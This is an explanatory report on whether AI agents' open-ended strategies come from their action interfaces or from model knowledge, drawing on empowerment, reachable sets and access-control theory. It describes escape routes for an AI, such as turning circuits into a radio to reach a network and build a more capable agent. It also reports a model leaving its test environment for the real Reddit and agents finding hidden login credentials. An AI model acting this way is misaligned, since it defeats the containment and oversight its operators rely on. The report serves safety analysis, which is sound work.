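# Whether an AI agent's open-endedness comes from its action interface or from its knowledge

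## Background: agents, actions and open-ended strategies

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. For some agents, a programmer could list in advance every way of reaching the goal. Others seem to have indefinitely many ways. These agents can act through something very flexible, such as a programming language or a web browser, and they also know a great deal about the world. Either could explain why their strategies seem open-ended. Four systems show how one explanation can hold without the other.

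A chess engine chooses one legal move at a time. In an evolving population of programs, software copies short programs with random changes, runs and scores each copy, and keeps the best scorers. In this example, the programs run on an ordinary computer with files and a network connection. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can act only by pressing one of ten buttons, such as "refund the customer" or "send the standard apology". A second copy of the same model has a web browser and a shell, a text window for giving a computer commands.

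If all four systems were given a goal that no designer had in mind, such as getting a signed form to an office in another city by Friday, the chess engine would have no relevant move. The ten-button model could think of several sensible plans but carry out none of them, unless one of its buttons happened to fit. The evolving population could in principle produce a program that orders a courier through a website, but random changes to code are very unlikely to arrive at one. The model with the shell could look up couriers, place an order, find out whether the office accepts a scan, or write to somebody who lives nearby. Only this model clearly has ways of reaching the goal that nobody listed. It shares its knowledge with the ten-button model and its range of actions with the evolving population, but neither of those systems has both. Whether knowledge or a wide range of actions would be enough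 alone is much less clear.

### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model is a program that continues text. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes it as a function that takes a finite sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, producing an essay or a computer program one token at a time.

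The probabilities come from training. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that in the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. To predict the next line of a tax guide or a bug report, a model has to have learned something about taxes and bugs. "Model knowledge" means whatever training has stored in this way about the world and how to do things. Later stages of training refine the model for particular uses.

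According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), such a model has no memory between calls and no loop, so by itself it answers one prompt and stops. In a tool call, the model outputs a request to use a tool, and other software carries it out. In an example from Liu, the model's output contains a short structured line that names a tool, "search", and gives it a query, "quasi-complete local ring", a term from algebra. The surrounding software detects the line, runs a literature search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then continues.

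A model's output is always a string of tokens, and whether some of it counts as an action depends on what receives it. A command to delete a file is only text for a person to read if the model writes it in a chat window, but the same command sent to a shell deletes the file. An agent's action interface therefore includes all the outputs by which it can affect anything outside itself, along with whatever executes or reads them. A closed menu, like the ten buttons, is an action interface whose options somebody has listed in advance and which takes no free-form content. An open interface, like the shell, is one whose outputs can combine into indefinitely many different effects. The boundary between the two is harder to define precisely than these examples suggest.

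The software surrounding the model is called the harness. It passes observations to the model, executes the model's actions, and supplies memory and tools. For example, the AI company Anthropic describes its programming product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Many people use "scaffolding" to mean much the same thing. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that a harness must meet. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and alter an environment, and manage what text the model sees. It must also contain at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model obeys.

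Practitioners often summarize this as agent = model + harness. That formula fits only two of the four systems, because the chess engine and the evolved programs don't contain a language model. To cover all four, the comparison needs the older, broader definition from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. There, an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

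### From predefined calls to code and screen control

Over the past few years, developers have given language models many more ways to act. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) surveys the main designs. In early systems such as Toolformer, the model picked a predefined function, such as a calculator, and filled in its arguments, such as a sum. This limits what can go wrong, but each call is independent of the others, and someone has to write a specification for every tool.

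Code actions remove much of the restriction. Each action is a program that the harness runs, so it can store a value, repeat a step or branch on a result. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves the programs that work and uses them to build later ones. SWE-agent, which repairs software, gives the model a simplified shell with a curated set of commands. More recent systems, such as Anthropic's computer use and OpenAI's Operator, work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. They can operate almost any program a person can, including programs without an API, but they are slow and often make mistakes. They are also more exposed to malicious instructions planted in web pages.

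Arunkumar and colleagues also describe an opposite shift in commercial systems, towards explicit workflow graphs. A developer fixes which steps are allowed and in what order, and the model makes only local decisions. Companies do this because they want behaviour they can debug and approve. Many capable models therefore choose from something close to a closed menu, which makes the ten-button system a more realistic example than it may seem.

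Sorting by interface and by knowledge gives each of the four systems a cell of its own.

| | Little knowledge of the world | Much knowledge of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed menu** | Chess engine | Language model with ten buttons |
| **Open interface** | Evolving population of programs | Language model with a shell and a browser |

Both divisions are matters of degree. A chess engine may contain a great deal of knowledge about chess, but it has none about couriers. Where the evolving population falls also depends on the computer that runs its programs. If that computer is sealed off and returns only a score, the programs can still express any calculation, but they can no longer affect much.

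In the table, the chess engine and the model with the shell differ in both interface and knowledge, so comparing them cannot show which one matters. The informative comparisons are within the right-hand column, where only the interface changes, and within the bottom row, where only the knowledge does.

### Two senses of "open-ended"

In this report, an agent's strategies are "open-ended" if the space of strategies has no practical bound, where a strategy is any course of action that could bring about the goal. This requires different kinds of strategy as well as a large number of them. Twenty presses on a ten-button panel allow 10²⁰ different sequences, and chess has far more possible games than anyone could write out, but every chess game consists of legal moves with the same few pieces on the same board. Hiring a courier and persuading the office to take a scan, by contrast, are different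 kinds of strategy, and a longer list would include further kinds. Liu draws a similar contrast in mathematics between competition problems, which are fairly like chess, with a fixed syllabus and a guaranteed solution, and research, which has "no fixed set of moves" and no guarantee that existing methods will be enough.

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes such as evolution in software, use "open-ended" in a different sense, to describe a process that keeps producing novelty. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define this idea formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or game-playing policies. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t tries to predict the one at a later time T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its average over chance.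 The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if two conditions hold.

- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies further ahead.
- **Learnability.** For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

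A television showing random noise illustrates why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. An observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, after which it never becomes less predictable, so it lacks novelty. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, each switch is surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but incomprehensible to a mouse.

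The two senses of open-endedness classify systems differently. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses from a closed set of legal moves, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because the successive policies it produced in training kept beating people who had studied the earlier ones. They count present-day foundation models, which include language models, as not open-ended, because training on a fixed dataset cannot supply endless novelty to an observer who can model that dataset. They allow that such a model might recombine ideas endlessly if something outside it checked the results. A language model with a shell could therefore have an unbounded space of strategies and still fail their test.

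One example from Hughes and colleagues is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty begins to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. Larger networks and more tasks each led to wider abilities. These limits are not quite the same as an interface or a body of knowledge, but the case shows that an agent's surroundings and the agent itself can both limit its open-endedness at the same time.

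### Why the question arose

Many accounts of agency are not specific to language models. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon. For compiling a literature review, a system that needs only the topic is more agentic than a search engine, which requires the user to choose the queries,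 read the papers and write the text.

Older algorithms show these characteristics too. Game-playing programs plan many moves ahead to win without being told how. Google has used reinforcement learning to control cooling in data centres, and YouTube, Meta and Spotify have used it to recommend content. A recommender that optimises a long-run measure such as engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences. Chan and colleagues note that even a simple predictor can, depending on its training, shift the interests it was only meant to predict. On this view, earlier systems already had these characteristics, and language-model agents have them to a greater degree.

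Chan and colleagues also explain breadth by noting that a system has a larger space of solutions to search when nobody specifies how to reach a goal. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a seemingly confusing move that surprised observers. This explanation is true, but it doesn't distinguish the four systems. A user can give the ten-button model and the model with the shell the same one-line instruction and leave the method equally open, but only the model with the shell can hire a courier to carry it out.

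Other writers see language-model agents as different in kind from earlier software agents, and one possible explanation is the models' knowledge. Earlier agents relied on handmade rules and on ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) calls language models "a fundamentally different approach" because they need much less of that manual work. Arunkumar and colleagues likewise describe a third paradigm, after rule-based and reinforcement-learning agents, and attribute it to the knowledge of the world that models gain in pretraining.

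The other possible source of open-endedness is the action interface. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. Anthropic similarly says that tools make its product Claude Code agentic, and that without them Claude can only respond with text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) takes an intermediate position, locating agency in the coupling of a model with its environment.

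These accounts describe how agents work, and the history behind them is a poor test of whether open-endedness comes from the interface or from knowledge, because agents gained both together. The agents that were given shells and browsers were the ones built on pretrained models. The two may also depend on each other. Arunkumar and colleagues remark that code actions suit language models partly because pretraining data contain so much code. Xu, Su and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of the same dependence in *Lemur*, which compared openly available models on agent tasks. Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model strong in ordinary language but weak in programming, averaged 20.25 on tasks that used a few simple tools, against 14.87 for the programming model CodeLlama-34B-INST. Models with strong programming skills did better at web browsing and at navigating a simulated house, where the range of possible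 actions is large. The models in the tool-use comparison differed in size as well as in training, so the result is suggestive at most. If it holds, a wider interface helps some models more than others.

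## What makes an action interface open

A fair comparison of interfaces has to set aside how good an agent is at using them. One way to do this is to consider every outcome the agent could bring about if it happened to pick the right actions, however unlikely it was to think of them. These outcomes make up the agent's reachable set.

### The reachable set

Suppose that at every step the world is in one state out of a set S, and that the agent chooses one action from a set A. The dynamics T are the rule for what happens next: T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The horizon n is the number of steps. From a starting state s₀, a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ leads to s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), then to s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), and so on up to a final state sₙ. The reachable set is

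Rₙ(s₀) = { sₙ : some sequence (a₁, …, aₙ) in Aⁿ leads from s₀ to sₙ }.

If transitions are random, T gives a probability for each possible next state, and the reachable set contains every state that some action sequence produces with a probability above zero, or above a chosen threshold.

This definition does not refer to how the agent chooses its actions. An evolving population of programs and a pretrained language model with the same shell on the same computer have the same reachable set, but they differ in how easily they find a useful sequence of actions.

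The number of reachable states cannot exceed the number of action sequences or the number of states in the world, so |Rₙ| ≤ min(|A|ⁿ, |S|). If an agent presses buttons 20 times on a panel of ten, none of which accepts further content, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. In a world with 500 states, those sequences have at most 500 outcomes, with an average of at least 2 × 10¹⁷ sequences leading to each. The number of states becomes the tighter limit at the third press, when the number of possible sequences rises from 100 to 1,000.

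Suppose a single action, "write and run", replaces the panel and takes a program 200 bytes long. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256²⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸², possible strings. Most of them aren't valid programs, and many valid programs do the same thing, but one use of this action still offers vastly more variety than 20 presses of the panel. Even so, if a program can only change the state of the same small world, the reachable set still has at most 500 members, because the world limits how many different things can happen, however many the agent can ask for.

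The number of action symbols matters even less. An agent with two buttons, marked 0 and 1, can spell out any 200-byte program in 1,600 presses, and an agent with ten digit buttons can do it in 482. If the software behind the buttons collects the presses and runs the resulting program, either agent can do everything that "write and run" allows, only more slowly. The language model with ten buttons in the earlier example has a closed menu because its software treats each press as a complete request, such as "refund the customer", and never as one character of a longer message. In the notation above, A alone doesn't determine whether an interface is open, because the same A can be paired with a different T.

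Rₙ counts the final states an agent can reach, so it doesn't distinguish between strategies that end in the same state. For example, sending a signed form by courier and sending a scanned copy might both get it accepted. Counting routes instead of final states would distinguish them, but if each of the ten buttons leads to a different next state, it would also count 10²⁰ distinct 20-step routes through the 500-state world. No formula determines which of those routes differ in kind, so someone still has to judge how varied the agent's strategies are.

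### Empowerment

The reachable set includes both states the agent can choose to bring about and states that merely might happen. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that distinguishes the two. They wanted to give adaptive systems a goal that nobody would have to redesign for each new task, and suggested that an agent should prefer situations in which it has more control. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players understood the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

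Their definition comes from the theory of communication. It treats the agent's n actions as a message, and the agent's sensor reading after the last action as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information that the reading could carry about the actions:

𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(aⁿ).

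Here Aⁿ is the sequence of actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the later reading, and I is their mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning the reading reduces uncertainty about the sequence. Because the maximum is taken over every way the agent could choose its actions, the result depends on the agent's situation, not on how it actually chooses them.

Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H measures uncertainty in bits. If every action sequence has exactly one result, knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the result, and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in an introduction also titled *Empowerment* (2013), conclude that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. For the 500-state world, this is log₂ 500, or about 9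 bits. Choosing freely among 10²⁰ sequences would amount to more than 66 bits, so most of the agent's apparent freedom has no effect on which state the world ends up in.

Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a maze, where an agent can step in four directions or stay where it is. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but even without walls they lead to only 61 different squares, which is just under 6 bits. Walls reduce the number further.

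When there is noise, an agent can have a large reachable set but little empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and pressing either one turns a lamp on or off with equal probability. Both states of the lamp are reachable, but empowerment is zero because it makes no difference which button the agent presses.

Klyubin and colleagues also count only the effects that an agent can later sense. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but this control adds nothing to the person's empowerment if the person never perceives the result. Similarly, being able to post letters adds nothing to an agent's empowerment if the agent never learns what became of them. This rule may be reasonable in a theory of what should motivate an organism, but it leaves out important effects when we judge what an agent could do to other people. The reachable set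 is the better guide for that purpose because it covers states of the world whether or not the agent can see them.

Neither measure accounts for whether the outcomes matter to any goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person. One is a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to anything the person wants. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person attain any of the four goals they might have, but it produces only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches.

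Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast empowerment with a measure that starts from a list of candidate goals and combines the person's probability of attaining each one if they pursued it. This measure is closer to what people usually mean by being able to do many things. But somebody has to supply the list, and open-ended agents are puzzling because they can pursue goals that no designer had in mind.

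Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, is also a maximum that an actual agent may fall far short of. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore estimate "effective empowerment", the influence an agent's actions have when it chooses them in its usual way. They tested language models on small text-based puzzles, including one in which the model moves around a grid containing movable boxes. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The available actions and the grid were the same, so the reachable set had not changed. Adding more boxes also widened the gap between the models' effective empowerment and the theoretical maximum.

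### Computation, causal reach and further resources

People who call an interface "open" or "general" may mean any of three properties, and an interface can have one without the others. Computational universality, or Turing-completeness, is the ability to express any computation, given enough time and memory. Causal reach is the ability to change things outside the system. Access to further resources is the ability to obtain things that let the agent do more later, such as passwords, money or people's help.

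| Interface | Universal computation | Causal reach | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter with no files or network | Yes | No | No |
| Button that refunds a customer | No | Yes | No |
| Email account, with no way to run code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shell with a network connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that has only the sealed interpreter can write a program to compare a thousand delivery routes and read the answer, but no program it writes can order a courier. The refund button computes nothing, yet each press moves real money. The email account doesn't run programs either, but a model can use it to ask for indefinitely many different things, because the people who read its messages can understand and act on almost any request. The email account is therefore an open interface without universal computation, and the sealed interpreter shows that universal computation isn't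 enough to make an interface open. An open interface needs a receiver that responds differently to indefinitely many combinations of the model's outputs and can act on the outside world.

The card game *Magic: The Gathering* is an extreme case of universality without reach. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, inside a two-player game. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each containing a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time, writes a new symbol and moves left or right. In the game, each cell is a creature. The creature's type, such as Elf or Rhino, stands for one of 18 symbols, and its strength represents the cell's distance from the head.

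The rules force one player, Alice, to cast a card that weakens every creature and kills the one at the head. Its death triggers another card, whose text the players altered in advance, to create a replacement. For example, "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a 2/2 white Sliver" means that if the machine reads symbol 1, it writes symbol 18 and moves left. Further forced cards strengthen the creatures on one side of the head and weaken those on the other, which moves the head along the tape. Alice wins if the program halts, and otherwise the game is a draw. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt, so no algorithm can determine the result of every such game.

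Once the machine is running, each player has exactly one legal course of play. The reachable set therefore contains a single state at every horizon, and empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero bits, even though the rules can carry out any computation. Whoever lays out the cards chooses the program, but that choice affects only the position of some cards and the result of a game. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) shows that another trading card game can also carry out any computation.

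Churchill and colleagues leave open whether any real game of Magic gives a player infinitely many "meaningfully different" moves. A player sometimes appears to have infinitely many moves, but this doesn't show that infinitely many of them are meaningfully different. The same difficulty arose in counting routes through the 500-state world, and having infinitely many options doesn't remove it.

Access to further resources is easy to overlook because its effect may not appear in the next few steps. In terms of the reachable set, an agent gains resources when it moves from a state s to a state s′ from which it can reach much more in the same number of steps. Song and colleagues measured an example by having language models work on the administration site of a simulated online shop with the automatic login removed. The agent first had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter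 them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did this in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) When usernames and passwords were analysed separately, the gap between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant only for passwords, perhaps because a correct username doesn't log the agent in without the correct password.

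The agent used the same kinds of action, clicking and typing, before and after the login page, but afterward they could affect more. Someone who assessed this interface by only its first few steps would have found that the agent could affect very little.

The same experiments show that higher estimated empowerment doesn't always mean more useful control. On tasks involving a simulated copy of Reddit, the model Qwen scored about as high on empowerment as two OpenAI models but performed poorly. In 40% of its runs, it left the simulation for external websites, including the real Reddit. It had causal reach beyond the test environment but made no progress on the task.

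### Judging a list of actions by reading it

If an agent can gain resources through a series of harmless-looking steps, the list of its permitted actions may not be enough to tell what it can do. The same problem arises on shared computers, where rules control which users may read or change which files. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can solve this problem in every case.

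Their model is a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. (Subjects count as objects too.) Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "own" or "read". A fixed, finite set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects or objects. A right leaks if a command enters it into a cell that didn't already contain it. Leaks aren't always bad, since any useful system lets people share things. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, could leak a particular right.

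Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give an example that shows how a list of command names can mislead. Alice owns one file, and nobody has the right to read anything. The six commands include one that creates an object and makes its creator the owner, and another called grantRead. The right "own" can leak because Alice can create a new file, but the right "read" never can, despite the command's name, because grantRead works only for a user who already has the right to read the file. With six simple commands, a careful reader can work this out.

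Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a right can leak. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of access rights, much as Churchill and colleagues later built one out of cards. Each subject stands for a cell of the tape and is linked to the next cell by owning the subject that stands for it. A right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol in the cell, and another such right marks the head's position and the machine's state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the head runs off the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, so a general test for leaks would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Even for one particular fixed set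 of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting table.

Harrison and colleagues showed that the question becomes decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. Such a command cannot both create an object and assign rights over it, which makes it much harder to build a tape. Tripunitara and Li later found that the original proof wrongly ignored commands that delete things, but they repaired it. The one-operation limit is severe enough to exclude even a simplified version of file protection in the Unix operating system, because creating a file there also makes somebody its owner.

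Another way to make the question decidable is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects, which every real computer has limited room for anyway. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so deciding it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Safety can be decided much faster in some practical designs. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts the general case with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder also presented in 1976, where the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

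An agent's tool list resembles these sets of commands. Each entry describes what one call does, but the worry is what a long series of calls could do. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible list. It doesn't show that any particular list is beyond analysis, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. The panel of ten buttons in a 500-state world is easy to analyze. A program can try each button in each state, at most 5,000 combinations, and find the exact reachable set without going through the 10²⁰ sequences. This works because the panel is closed, the world is small, and the world's dynamics are known.

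For real tools, the first obstacle is usually that nobody has written down T. Harrison and colleagues could assume an exact definition of every command. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that permissions for AI agents usually name an interface but not its effects. Permission to call a tool named mail.send, for example, doesn't specify which mail the agent will send. Even a short list of tools is hard to interpret when the tools have free-text fields like this one. A provider can also change what a tool does without changing its name or inputs. Limiting each agent may also fail to limit the whole task. For example, two agents that are each allowed one purchase can buy the same item twice.

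Wei and Xiong propose that an agent's permissions should instead list effects, such as which data it may disclose and to whom, or how much money it may spend. Each tool would come with a contract that specifies its effects, and software would check every call against the permissions. They prove that this checking is sound if the contracts are true, but writing a true contract for a tool requires knowing what the tool can do.

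In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw a related conclusion about testing. They describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from confidential records, which it could process on the user's own computer or send to an outside service. Either plan would produce the report, but the second would disclose the records. A test in which the assistant happened to work locally would not show whether it could have sent them out. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that evaluations should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour. In the terms used here, evaluations should estimate the reachable set as well as sample from it.

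### Rich domains and the limits of physical influence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that it is rarely safe to assume an agent's options are as narrow as they look. He calls a domain "rich" relative to human intelligence if its space of possibilities is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if people can't easily use what they know of its workings to prove that a given event or goal is out of reach.

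Chess as a formal game meets only the first condition. Nobody can search all of it, but its rules do set absolute limits. A bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, and no series of legal moves will deliver a form to an office. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry in an online collection of explanations, lists other ways to win when people play chess in the real world. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, move pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent had cheated. The most exotic suggestion is to make badly designed circuits act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network and build a more capable agent there. Almost all real-world domains are rich, on this account, because most things in the real world are entangled with many others.

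To make the claim more precise, Arbital restates it as a probability about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. Arbital holds that people should assign a probability of at least one third to any superintelligence being "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than reporting what is provable in standard set theory. Roughly, this means that people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. The one-third figure is meant to make the claim definite and doesn't come from data.

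An agent can be uncontainable in this sense because it thinks better than its observers. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its every move could play at least as well as it did. A less capable agent can also surprise people by searching a part of the space that they find hard to search. Neither is possible in a small enough domain. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital adds that this guarantee holds only if the player cannot act outside the game, since every game and every computer is part of the physical world.

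The options in the chess list require very different interfaces. A human player can offer candy or move a piece unseen because they have a voice and hands. A chess program that outputs only legal moves has neither, so it cannot bribe the referee. It could still influence a human opponent a little by choosing moves likely to confuse that particular person. How rich a domain is for an agent therefore depends on the agent's action interface as well as on the domain.

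Defenders of the general claim could reply that the program also runs on a physical machine and that its calculations change electrical currents, which affect everything nearby to some degree. Arbital's own working notes contain a good objection to this reply. A pebble thrown on Earth slightly changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, so the two are physically entangled, but the thrower gains no usable control, because even an advanced AI couldn't isolate an effect on the Moon that it could steer. Empowerment distinguishes this kind of influence from control. If outcomes include the Moon's exact position, each throw reaches a slightly different outcome, and the reachable set is enormous. But other disturbances swamp those differences, so the Moon's position carries practically no information about the throw, and the channel has almost no capacity.

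This objection seems right, but it narrows the claim more than it refutes it. It works for the pebble because people understand gravity well enough to be confident that no clever throw would succeed. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a persuasive message can get a reader to do. To show that an agent's options are narrow, its designers would have to make this kind of argument for each channel through which it can affect anything. Arbital's notes describe one such line of research, which would restrict an AI that only answers questions so severely that its domain becomes narrow and its designers can know that it is.

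Richness also depends on what observers can rule out, which differs from what the agent can do. A domain can be rich because people can't prove that it has no loophole, even if the agent would never find one. The agent can also know something that its observers don't. Arbital calls this strong uncontainability and illustrates it with an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century wanted cool houses and could have thought of running river water past the walls. The materials for an air conditioner were already in the ground, but people shown a sketch of one wouldn't have recognised it as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works.

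## What a model's knowledge contributes

Knowledge changes which outcomes an AI agent is likely to find, but not the set of outcomes it can reach. Similarly, knowledge would have made eleventh-century builders more likely to make an air conditioner without changing what they were physically able to build.

A prior is one way to describe what a model's knowledge contributes. It is the set of probabilities a system gives to candidate actions or programs before trying any of them. The probability that a language model will write a given command is the product of its next-token probabilities for the tokens in that command.

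### The cost of finding a strategy

Suppose a system draws candidate programs from its prior and tests them one at a time until one works. Let q be the probability that a single draw works, and t the time each test takes. The first success comes on try k with probability (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹q, so the average number of tries is 1/q and the expected search time is t/q. If several programs would work, q is the sum of their probabilities.

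This assumes that a failed test takes no longer than a successful one. In practice, some programs never stop, and a few of those that do may run so long that the average running time is infinite. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, deal with this by stopping each trial after t steps and starting again. If F(t) is the probability that a trial succeeds within t steps, the expected work is t/F(t). A system that doesn't know the best cutoff can vary it on a fixed schedule, which increases the expected work by only a logarithmic factor.

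Guessing at random doesn't make this search faster on average. In an example from Achille and Soatto, a system has to find a string of n bits by checking whole candidates, of which there are 2ⁿ. If it guesses the first k bits and searches the rest exhaustively, it needs only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, but the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Dividing the number of steps by this probability gives 2ⁿ again. To search faster, the system needs some reason to favour the right bits.

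A more methodical system would test the best prospects first. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to choosing bets in a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but different odds and prices. The cheapest way to win, on average, is to start with the bet that has the highest probability per dollar and work down. For programs, testing time corresponds to the price of a bet, but the system usually doesn't know it in advance. It can set a time limit T, run each candidate for at most its probability times T, and double T if nothing works. Since the probabilities add up to at most one, a round takes no longer than T. If a solution has probability p and takes time t to test, Solomonoff puts the total search time below 2t/p. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) calls t/p the "conceptual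 jump size" of a problem.

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a similar procedure, now known as universal search. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms, either of which might be faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's method extends this to all programs by giving a program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. Finding an ℓ-bit program that needs time t therefore takes about 2^ℓ × t. This is the t/q formula with a prior that depends only on program length.

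Universal search will eventually solve any problem that has a computable solution and a way of checking it. For a given type of problem, it is slower than the best program by a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem but doubles with each extra bit in that program. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's remark that "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." A 500-bit program is only 63 bytes long. Schmidhuber also estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the limits set by physics, might take one minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, while a 300-bit program of the same kind would remain out of reach for centuries.

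These search times are for a search without useful knowledge. *The program is still there* (2026) points out that Levin's result is an upper bound. A search with a better prior can be much faster on the problems that prior suits.

### One command under two priors

Suppose an agent has a shell and needs to get a signed form to another city. A sensible first step is the command `grep -ril courier ~/`, which lists every file in the user's home folder that contains the word "courier". The command is 20 characters long, and a standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space. An agent typing 20 characters uniformly at random would produce this command on average once in 95²⁰, or about 10^39.6, tries, which would take about 10²³ years at a billion tries per second.

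Now suppose a language model divides the same command into eight tokens and gives each one in turn a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole command is 0.5⁸, so the model needs about 256 tries. At one try per second, that takes a little over four minutes. Both agents use the same shell and differ only in their priors.

On a logarithmic scale, the random typist's search is about 131 bits and the model's is 8 bits, so the model's prior shortens the search for this command by about 123 bits. More generally, Achille and Soatto prove that for tasks with a reliable checker, the logarithm of the largest speed-up that training data can give equals the algorithmic information the data share with the solution. This is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten the shortest description of the solution. The result is a ceiling for an ideal learner, and an actual model may gain less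 from the same data.

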